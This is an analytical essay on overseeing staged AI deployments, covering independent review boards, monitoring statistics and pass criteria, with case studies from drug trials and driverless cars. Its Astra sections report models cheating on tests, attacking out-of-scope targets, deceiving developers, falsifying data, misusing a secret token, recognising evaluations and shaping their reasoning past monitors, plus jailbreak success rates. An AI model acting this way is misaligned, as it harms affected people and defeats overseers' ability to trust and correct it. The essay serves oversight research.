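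Before or soon after the trial starts, the committee and the company agree on a charter that sets out when the committee will review the results, what it will see, and how much harm or benefit should lead it to recommend stopping. (The next section covers the statistics of such rules.) For each review, an independent statistician prepares the comparison between the groups. The committee may first talk to the company in an open session, then examines the comparison in a closed one. It recommends that the trial continue, change or stop, and a recommendation to continue reveals almost nothing about the results. The company makes the final decision.

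Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, shows that an independent committee's findings can lead a company to abandon a product it has been promoting. The trial had about 15,000 patients. On 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive was praising the drug to investors. On 2 December, the committee told Pfizer that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug.

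The data monitoring committee couldn't have forced Pfizer to stop, but it had evidence that management lacked, and rules written before anyone knew what the evidence would show. A company that ignored a recommendation to stop would have had to explain itself to regulators, ethics boards and eventually the families. OpenAI's committee has more formal power than any data monitoring committee, but it probably depends on the company for most of what it knows.

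An AI board could adopt the same kind of charter. Before the first outside user gets a model, the charter would list the expansions that need the board's view, the data the board will receive before each one, and the results that would lead it to recommend a hold. The board could also use an independent statistician, so that someone outside the launch team gives it the figures. Closed sessions would help members speak freely.

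An AI board can't have the exclusive access to results that a drug trial's board has, because the developer has to watch its own logs to run the service and catch abuse. The developer will therefore see trouble at least as soon as the board does. The nearest substitute is for an outside body to design and run tests, then send the results to the board and the developer at the same time. A staged release also usually lacks the comparison group that a drug trial has, so an AI board would have to interpret messier evidence. The board would also need to publish its recommendations, at least after the release, because there is no equivalent of a drug regulator to ask why the company ignored them.

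### Appointment, pay and access

Most of these bodies are only partly independent, judging by who appoints them. OpenAI chose its four assessors and, in many cases, approves each member of their teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Anthropic's trustees elect their successors, which protects them better from management. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor.

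Pay is a less reliable sign of independence. OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire. METR and Transluce take no fee, though they may accept computing or API credits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but acknowledges that developers supply access and tokens that it also uses for research. An unpaid assessor can still fear losing access. Drug companies pay the members of data monitoring committees, but this does little damage to the members' independence because the fee doesn't depend on what they conclude. Whether OpenAI can decline to renew Apollo's contract after a harsh report would matter more than the fee itself. A fund that all the developers pay into, with someone else choosing the assessor, would remove most of that pressure.

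Access to evidence should probably count for more than either. A fully independent board that sees only the product team's slides is likely to approve whatever the team recommends. In October, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. However, METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, so it can look for failures that OpenAI didn't think of.

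The right to publish and the power to block can partly substitute for each other. If a board can block but never explains its decisions, the public has to trust that it was diligent, as with Kolter's two delays. An assessor without the power to block can still make an expansion embarrassing if it can publish freely and its report arrives in time.

### Are outsiders too slow and too ignorant?

Timing is a serious problem for the embedded assessors. Apollo's engagement lasts four months, but OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only a month after its predecessor. At that pace, OpenAI could release several more models before an assessment ended.

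Part of the answer is to do the slow work before the board has to decide. Assessors can spend months checking whether a developer's tests and monitors work well, and the board can then use their findings to review a particular expansion within a week. The committee in the torcetrapib trial could act over a weekend because it had settled its rules and how it would receive data years before. A slow board also can't delay an emergency response if the developer can still hold or withdraw a model alone. The board could approve groups of users with urgent needs separately.

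Expertise is harder to secure. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack initially had two days on site, and six in total. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the investigators had other AI agents do much of the reading, though they considered these agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that their analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A committee of part-time directors would struggle more than these specialists did with a single incident.

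Some of this is a shortage of time and staff, which money can fix. OpenAI's 2025 agreement obliges the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if they disagree about how much. The committee could ask for ten full-time analysts. It can also know less than OpenAI's engineers about how Astra works, as long as it knows enough to recognise when they have not answered its question and holds the expansion until they do.

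## What monitoring evidence can show

A committee that questions engineers about expanding a model's deployment needs to know how much the engineers' evidence can prove. Six kinds of evidence are usually available at the time of the decision.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | What the model can do, and how it behaves on tasks the testers chose | The model may recognise the test or cheat on it, or do better later with more computing power |
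| Attempts to break safeguards | How much effort a skilled attacker needs | Testers stop when their budget runs out, and attackers can share what they find |
| Flagged use | How often a monitor raises an alarm | A worse monitor raises fewer alarms |
| Confirmed incidents | Harm that somebody noticed and traced to the model | A low count may mean that nobody looked |
| Outside tests | Much the same as the developer's tests, but run by people with no launch date to meet | Testers may have only days of access, or publish after the release |
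| Time to detect and stop a problem | How long a fault goes on doing damage | It leaves out faults that nobody has noticed |

Errors in measuring a model's capabilities can be large. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that cheats can appear to have a skill it lacks. Testers can also underrate a model because they usually cap the computing power it may use. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability.

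A useful measure of safeguards is how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). The AI Security Institute's testers could still bypass every system in some way. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other attackers can use it without having to find their own.

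Incident counts lag behind events. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack a week after it happened, so a count taken during that week would have missed it. AISI had a similar problem with agents it was testing. They took unsanctioned action on the live internet from 25 to 28 July, in 19 instances across 122 test attempts, according to a passage of AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

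A developer should report the time to detect a problem separately from the time to stop it. If a fault causes ten harmful events a day, and the developer takes a week to notice it and an hour to switch the model off, about seventy events will happen. Switching the model off faster would barely reduce that number.

### The rule of three

Even a perfectly clean record leaves room for harm, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a harmful event occurs in a share p of sessions, and the sessions are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no event in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

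(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Monitoring usually misses some events. If it catches a share s of them, a session produces a detected event with probability ps, and the same steps give a bound of 3/(ns).

Suppose trusted users run 10,000 sessions, and monitoring that catches half of all harmful events detects none. The upper bound on the rate of harmful events is then 3/(10,000 × 0.5), or 6 in 10,000 sessions. If the public then runs 10 million sessions, the developer cannot rule out up to 6,000 harmful events. The true number may be zero, but to rule out more than ten in those 10 million sessions, the developer would first need about six million sessions with no detected harm under the same monitoring.

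The calculation also assumes that the sessions are independent, which they often aren't. If the 10,000 sessions come from 50 companies and each company uses the model in one way, the developer has something closer to 50 observations. Fifty observations would give a bound of 6% even with perfect monitoring.

The share s is hard to know, but a developer can estimate it by planting violations and counting how many its monitors catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test, in which OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's own systems while doing a real coding task, and to hide the sabotage. A sensitive monitor that saw everything Astra did caught nearly all of the sabotage. The production system sometimes failed to give it the top priority rating, which pages the security team. So s depends on whether "catching" a violation means recording it or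 paging the security team. If s were 10% in the worked example, the bound would rise to 30 in 10,000.

The calculation doesn't hold when the users change. For misuse, p is the share of sessions run by attackers multiplied by the share of those sessions in which the safeguards fail. Vetted users may include no attackers, which would make p zero however weak the safeguards are, so observing more of their sessions doesn't help estimate p for the public. The developer can't easily correct for this by estimating how many attackers the public contains. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as still immature.

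The bound is more useful for unauthorised action by the model, provided the next users will give it similar tools and tasks.

### Looking more than once

Developers watch their logs every day, and repeated checks raise the chance of expanding deployment wrongly. Suppose a developer will tolerate fewer than one harmful event per 1,000 sessions, and the model's true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. Assume for simplicity that monitoring catches every event. If the developer checks once, after 3,000 sessions, it will see no events and wrongly expand about 5% of the time. If it does see an event, it might keep monitoring and expand if it has seen only one event after about 4,750 sessions, or only two after about 6,300. Each check alone has a 5% error rate, but a developer that expands as soon as any check is passed has an error rate of 9.4%, and further checks would raise it.

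Restarting the count after an event is worse. If the developer patches something after each event and begins a new run of 3,000 sessions, the chance of getting at least one clean run in ten tries is 40%, even when the patches do nothing. A new count is appropriate if a patch worked, but someone should demonstrate that it did before the count restarts.

Medical trials have the same problem, and the charters of their monitoring committees address it with sequential stopping rules. Five evenly spaced looks at the data, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, give an overall chance of about 14%. Pocock's method brings this back to 5% by using a threshold of about 1.6% at each look. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at the early looks and relaxes the threshold to about 4% at the last one. Trial designers often prefer it because it makes a premature declaration of success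 very unlikely and keeps the final threshold close to 5%.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, suits logs that arrive continuously. The developer chooses an acceptable event rate, such as 1 in 10,000 sessions, and an unacceptable one, such as 1 in 1,000, and keeps a running score of which fits the data better. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, it may expand after about 3,300 clean sessions. Each event adds about 2,600 sessions to the requirement, and the developer holds off on expanding if two events occur in the first 1,800 sessions. If monitoring catches half of the events, these session counts double. The developer can check after every session without raising the chance of error, as long as it doesn't change the two rates during the test.

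These rules mainly need to protect against expanding too early. A developer that constantly checks for reasons to stop will have some false alarms, but these only delay expansion. The developer shouldn't wait for results to cross a statistical boundary before responding to a severe event.

Evaluators have begun to use related ideas for a different purpose, saving computing power. AISI's open-source tool optstop keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. It doesn't show whether the measured rate is acceptable.

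### What the Astra tests found

OpenAI and outside testers compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures below come from OpenAI and its system card, except those for AISI's simulation, which come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | 91.5% | 59% |
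| Attacked off-limits targets in OpenAI's "honeypot" test | 0% | 55.4% |
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in AISI's simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| Falsified data in Apollo's simulated research task | 17 of 10,000 runs | 36 of 100 runs |
| Severe flags in OpenAI's replay of 54,218 real tasks | 34 | 73 |

According to the system card, OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that also protect the public version. The full system should therefore do better than 91.5%. The comparison with Sol is less fair than it looks, because OpenAI's attacker models wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned the attacks.

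Forlini pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5% of requests. Attackers can retry, and if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests fail however often someone repeats them, but retries do matter. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections. The red-teaming company Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that at least one would succeed 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for Sol. (The two tests used different attacks, so retries explain only part of the gap.)

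If refusal performance is the only criterion, these results support moving the public from Sol to the guarded version of Astra. They don't show that the remaining risk is tolerable, because Astra can do more damage than Sol when it complies with a harmful request.

OpenAI built the honeypot test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face. It hid a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked that infrastructure in more than half of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks.

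AISI's test also used cyber challenges that were too hard, but here the temptation was internet access that appeared to be on by accident. Earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. The test was a simulation, and Astra's cyber classifiers were switched off. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often asked for permission first and got an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and the older GPT-5.5 never asked, but Sol attacked much less often than Astra and GPT-5.5 completed no attacks.

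Two tests measure nearly the same thing, whether a model stays within bounds when its task is too hard, but they rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders. Perhaps OpenAI's training taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone but not other people's software. Or Astra may have attacked because it detected that AISI's internet was fake. A committee that had seen only OpenAI's honeypot result could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

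The wording of the task also affects how often the model misbehaves. In the AISI figures reported in OpenAI's release-day card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These figures differ from the later 29.2%, presumably because they come from a different version of the test. With two events, the rule of three uses 6.3 instead of 3, so the true rate under the more explicit instructions could still be about 1.3%.

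AISI's result matters most for expansions that weaken the classifiers or give Astra more freedom online. The standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so ordinary subscribers have some protection. The case for delaying expansion is stronger for security teams that would get a version with fewer blocks, at least until OpenAI shows that its sandboxing and monitoring can stop such an attack.

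Outside tests also found a large rise in capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on the easiest tasks in a test against real software and hardware, Astra succeeded 63% of the time and Sol 14%. On 1 December, three months after the release, AISI announced that Astra had taken over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and Sol in none. Applying the logic of the rule of three to successes instead of failures puts Astra's success rate under those conditions at 76% or more, with 95% confidence.

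Those test conditions favored the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no security team responding to attacks, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI had already rated Astra as Critical, so the result mostly confirmed a decision to restrict it. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, the result would have corrected that rating only after millions of people could have had access.

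### Tests built from real usage

Testers design honeypots and impossible tasks to provoke bad behaviour, so failure rates on these tests are a poor guide to everyday use. OpenAI avoided this problem by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one, while another model simulated the responses of the tools they called. OpenAI's monitor then graded what they did on a severity scale from 0 to 4.

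Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, an employee asked Astra for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret token and used it, without asking, to read Slack messages as that service. Astra got 34 flags at this level and Sol got 73, a difference too large to be chance.

The difference could still come partly from the monitor. OpenAI judged misalignment by reading the models' written reasoning, and found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's violations were less than half its rate for Sol's, the models' true violation rates would be about equal. OpenAI could check this by planting the same violations in both models' transcripts.

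The absolute numbers matter more for a wide release. At the same rate, ten million tasks would produce about 6,300 severe flags. Neither model got a severity 4 flag, which marks an action as part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor missed none, the rule of three means that this result is consistent with up to about 550 such actions in ten million tasks. Both figures apply only if the public's tasks resemble those of OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI regards the replay as better evidence about internal use than about safety outside the company.

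*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing conclusions about alignment from flag counts on mundane tasks. This is a fair objection to concluding that Astra can be trusted in general, but the replay supports the narrower claim that Astra probably oversteps less often than Sol in routine coding.

### Models that recognise tests

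Like Google's Argon, Astra sometimes recognises that it is being tested. In the replay, its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo had only three days for testing, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Evaluation awareness also weakens the evidence from 20,000 control runs in which Astra falsified no data. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5 in 10,000 on the falsification rate, but only for situations that Astra would treat the same way as those runs.

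These percentages count test awareness only when a model writes it down. Astra can control its written reasoning much better than Sol. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. If Astra doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weaker evidence that it is unaware of the test than it was for Sol.

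More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognize that they are being evaluated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. That realism is difficult to maintain. In April, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Even realistic tests may miss sabotage. AISI found none in three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it was confident of success.

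When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a pass loses more of its value as evidence than a failure does. The model may pass because it knows someone is watching, but it may also fail because it thinks nothing in the test is real, which is AISI's main doubt about its Astra result. Such a failure still matters, because a model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation is safe only if it never mistakes a real system for a simulated one. According to OpenAI's card, other developers' models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they acted out of bounds.

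### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Small tests can miss rare behaviour. Astra falsified data in 17 of Apollo's 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs, as it did for Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

Running millions of tests is expensive, so some researchers try to extrapolate from smaller samples, using methods such as the one Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). An ordinary test records only whether a prompt produced a harmful answer, while this method estimates the probability that it would, even if that probability is tiny. In a sample of a thousand prompts, most might have a negligible chance of producing harm, and a few might have a somewhat higher chance. The researchers fit a curve to the riskiest prompts and use it to predict how risky the worst prompt would be in a much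 larger set. Their forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample.

For a stage decision, this method could turn "we saw nothing" into an estimate of what ten million sessions would produce. It assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, so it can predict what happens when a developer admits many more users like the existing ones, but not what happens when attackers arrive with their own prompts.

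### Evidence to expand, and evidence to stop

Evidence should justify an expansion only if an unsafe model or a weak safeguard would probably have produced a different result. The best candidate is a serious attempt by outsiders to break the exact safeguards that the next users will face, with access to the final version and as many retries as a real attacker would have. Detection tests also qualify if the developer plants realistic violations and measures, in unannounced drills, how long its staff take to notice and stop them. A clean monitoring record can help justify an expansion when unauthorised action is the main concern and the next users will have similar tools and tasks. Even then, the developer should multiply the record's upper bound on the rate of unauthorised actions per session by the expected number of sessions, and consider whether it could tolerate that many.

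Other evidence should be used only to stop an expansion, not to justify one. One confirmed incident shows that a failure is possible, but a lack of incidents among vetted users is weak evidence about public use. A rise in flags is a reason to hold, but flags may also fall because the monitor has become weaker. Misconduct in a test such as OpenAI's honeypot is also a reason to hold, but a model may behave well because it recognises the test. High capability scores can stop an expansion too, while low scores may only mean that the testers used too little computing power.

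By this standard, OpenAI's jailbreak tests and red teaming could support opening the guarded version of Astra to the public if the attacks were as persistent as real ones. Neither the honeypot result nor the fall in severe flags should have counted in favour of opening it. AISI's simulation should have been allowed as grounds for holding back any version with weaker classifiers.

If any one of many tests can stop an expansion, false alarms become more likely. Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly stop a safe expansion 23% of the time. The developer can limit the harm from false alarms by treating a bad result as a reason to pause the expansion while it looks for the cause. It shouldn't rerun the test until the model passes, since repeated looks make it more likely that an unsafe model will pass by chance.

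## Criteria fixed in advance and criteria left to judgement

Someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to expand a model's deployment. That decision can rest on a pass mark set in advance or on a judgement made once the evidence is in. Lawyers would call the first a rule and the second a standard.

### Rules and standards

The two kinds of criteria differ in when their content is settled. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, called a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if an adjudicator settles it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a driver learns what "unreasonable" meant only when a court decides.

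Rules usually take more work to write than standards but less work to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends 50 working days writing a rule and one day applying it to each case, while a standard takes five days to write and ten days per case. The rule takes less total time from the sixth case onwards. Rules also tend to shape behaviour better when people can easily find out what they require. For example, engineers know what to aim for if a classifier must miss fewer than 1% of attacks, but not if it must only be "adequate".

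Kaplow separated how simple a rule is from when it is set. The common complaint that rules are crude applies to simple rules, and a rule set in advance can have forty conditions if someone is willing to write them.

The stakes and the developer's control over the decision both favour fixing the criteria for stage decisions in advance. The cost argument alone favours standards, since a developer may expand a given model only a handful of times and the next model will differ. But 50 days of staff time is trivial compared with the stakes. The developer also holds roles that the law usually separates. In law, a legislature writes the command, a driver acts and a court judges, whereas a developer that decides on its own expansion does all three. If the criterion is "safe enough", the company can decide what that means after it has seen the results and promised customers a launch.

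A better argument for standards is that new models can behave in unforeseen ways. Nobody writing a framework in 2024 would have included a condition about a thousand test agents organising an attack on a shared message board. However, a criterion for an expansion only has to be set before the results it will be applied to are known. A developer can write it after the pre-release tests, when it knows roughly what the model can do, and before the first outside user logs in. By then the developer has most of the information a later judgement would use, but its staff don't yet know which pass mark would suit them.

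Fixing criteria in advance matters most when nobody can undo a mistake. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping rollback and shutdown available. By that reasoning, a decision to publish weights needs a fixed criterion far more than a decision to add a subscription tier does.

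### A model advancement rule

Suppose 20,000 business users have an AI agent that can operate their email and files, and its developer wants to offer it to the public with the same tools and safeguards. The developer expects ten million sessions a month. A rule covering unauthorised action might read as follows.

1. The measure is the rate of serious unauthorised actions per session. Two reviewers from outside the product team confirm each one. The safety team plants violations during the same period to estimate what share the monitor catches, and corrects the rate for those it misses.
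2. The 95% upper bound on that rate must be below 1 in 100,000 sessions.
3. The observation period lasts at least 30 days and 600,000 sessions. The safety team calculates the bound once, at the end. After a failure, a new period starts only when someone outside the product team has shown that the fix works.
4. The head of safety, who does not report to the head of product, decides and signs.
5. The chief executive may expand despite a missed condition only with the agreement of the board's safety committee. The record must state which condition the model missed, by how much, why the expansion should go ahead anyway and when the exception expires. The company publishes it within a week. The head of safety may hold an expansion that meets every condition, and must also give a reason.

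If the monitor catches half of all violations, 600,000 sessions with nothing detected are just enough to meet the threshold, and a single detected event at that volume would fail it. The threshold still leaves room for up to 100 serious actions a month among the public. Someone has to decide whether that is tolerable, but the rule at least makes them do it early and with a number in view. (Misuse needs its own rule, based on outside attacks on the safeguards.)

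The developer could meet this rule and still miss its purpose. If only a tenth of the business sessions use tools and the rest are harmless questions, the record contains only 60,000 sessions in which anything could have gone wrong, and the bound for those is 1 in 10,000. If half of the public's sessions use tools, there could then be 500 serious actions a month instead of 100. Planting obvious violations has a similar effect. If the monitor catches half of the planted violations but only a tenth of the real ones, the true bound again allows 500 serious actions a month.

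The company could also make the agent ask for confirmation at every step during the 30 days and drop that setting a week after launch. Or it could connect the agent to 40 new apps the day after the head of safety signs. A product team could do all of this without bad faith, because it has ordinary reasons to count all sessions, test the monitor on clear cases and remove an annoying prompt.

More conditions would close some of these gaps, but probably not all. An easier fix is to add one standard to the rule, requiring the head of safety to certify that the observed sessions resemble the ones to come. The company would still use fixed numbers to determine how much evidence it needs, while the head of safety would judge whether it is the right evidence.

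### Driverless cars in California

California already regulates the staged expansion of one kind of AI system, driverless vehicles, in roughly this way. Under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

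The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules, also covers changes after the first permit. A manufacturer needs new DMV approval before it can operate in a new area or on a new type of road, raise its vehicles' top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, change its operating hours, use a different vehicle model or drop a restriction such as one on bad weather. Each application requires an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 25,000 test miles across the conditions in which the cars will operate.

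The rules set a minimum mileage but no pass mark for the results. An applicant for a first permit submits records of collisions, hard braking and, depending on the type of system, failures or stranded vehicles. The DMV then decides whether the cars pose an "unreasonable risk". That is a pure standard, and mileage alone couldn't replace it. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a manufacturer would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. A clean record after 50,000 miles provides almost no evidence on that question. The required miles can reveal frequent faults, and they prevent a company from applying on the strength of simulations alone.

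The list of changes that need approval covers where, when and how the cars drive, but omits how many there are. A company with 100 cars in San Francisco could put 1,000 on the same streets without applying for an amendment, much as an AI developer can multiply its users without a new review. The DMV can reduce a fleet later if it sees a problem.

In 2023, California regulators applied an earlier version of this system to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 10 August the state's Public Utilities Commission, which separately licenses paid passenger service, let Cruise charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. Eight days later, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over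 with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, because officials had not seen the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. It later commissioned an investigation, which found that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators over a poor connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

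By then, Cruise's cars had driven well over a million miles without a driver, far more than any mileage condition would require. No numerical requirement in the rules would have ruled out a car that misread a rare situation, so the DMV needed its judgement-based standard to act. The complaint about the video involved something closer to a fixed rule, and the current regulations still let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a manufacturer misrepresents anything related to safety. Anyone reviewing an AI deployment should want the same power, since every criterion depends on honest reports.

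### The EU's Code and uneven criteria

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to define their own tiers for each systemic risk. Signing is one way to comply with the AI Act, though *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other means. According to the passage of the Code quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable and goes ahead only if it is.

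That decision must include a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed, such as skills that improve after the assessment or safeguards that attackers get around. For example, if a developer's limit is a 50% success rate on some dangerous task, and its tests tend to underestimate the success rate by 15 percentage points, it should act when they show 35%. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office a report with its reasons for proceeding, including the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This last requirement could be useful for later expansions, because a developer that justified a release by the vetting of its users would have to acknowledge that the justification no longer holds if it stops vetting them.

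The Code fixes the form of the criteria, and the developer fills in the content. The developer could choose a lenient tier, and the AI Office would have to argue about the justification. In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues point out that the regulator sets the number. Failures that would prevent a safe landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. (Marta Ziosi also helped to chair one of the groups that drafted the Code.)

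British nuclear regulation combines fixed limits with judgement. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, an operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which takes judgement. AI developers might find this structure easier to adopt than a single threshold, because they would need to agree in advance only on the clear cases.

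Most companies define capability thresholds, which indicate whether a model could contribute to a harm but not how likely or severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use these thresholds differently. Some stop a release when a model crosses one, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. Many companies leave out a safety margin.

Companies also word their thresholds differently. For biological weapons, the OpenAI framework in METR's comparison measured a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, while Google's used a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. The same model with the same test results could plausibly cross one company's threshold but not another's. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds as flexible while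 the science is young. That is a reasonable defence of a standard, but such thresholds leave outsiders unable to compare two companies' decisions.

The frameworks also tend to assess each risk separately, without stating a criterion for the total risk. If a model posed five independent risks of catastrophe, each with a 1% chance per year, and a framework accepted 1% for each, the model would pass every assessment with a combined risk of nearly 5% per year.

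### Rewriting the rules after an incident

OpenAI announced in August 2026, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The old version had a gap in its rules for models still in development. A model rated High needed full safeguards before deployment but only security controls during development. Safeguards during development became compulsory only at Critical. The July attack happened in a test, before any release, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model as Critical. Refusing to revise the criteria after that would have meant following a rule the company knew to be wrong.

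But pressure can weaken criteria as easily as it strengthens them, and one revision can do both. OpenAI's November procedures addressed part of the gap with a safety review before internal use, but they were vaguer about the Safety Advisory Group's role. (Anthropic's change to its pause commitment in February, which a later section covers, was a clearer case of loosening.)

All twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for their own revision, while nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The field is young enough that companies need to be able to revise their criteria, but it would make sense to treat tightening and loosening differently. A stricter criterion could apply immediately, even to a model already under review, while a looser one could wait for the next model or for an outside body's agreement. If nobody can tell whether a change tightens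 or loosens a criterion, as when an overall judgement replaces a number, the company should treat it as a loosening.

California's SB 53 partly fixes criteria in advance. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer can therefore still loosen a criterion, release the model under the new one and publish the justification afterwards, although anyone can compare the two versions.

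### Secret criteria

Some criteria are set in advance but kept secret, such as the launch thresholds that Google reported Argon had met, or the classified US benchmark for cyber capabilities. A secret rule can still bind the person who applies it if someone else has a copy and can check. But a developer who hasn't seen the rule can't design safeguards to meet it, and the public can't object that it is too weak. Most of the advantage Kaplow found in rules depends on people knowing them before they act.

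Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but a reviewer can get much of that benefit by hiding only the test items, as examiners do when they publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

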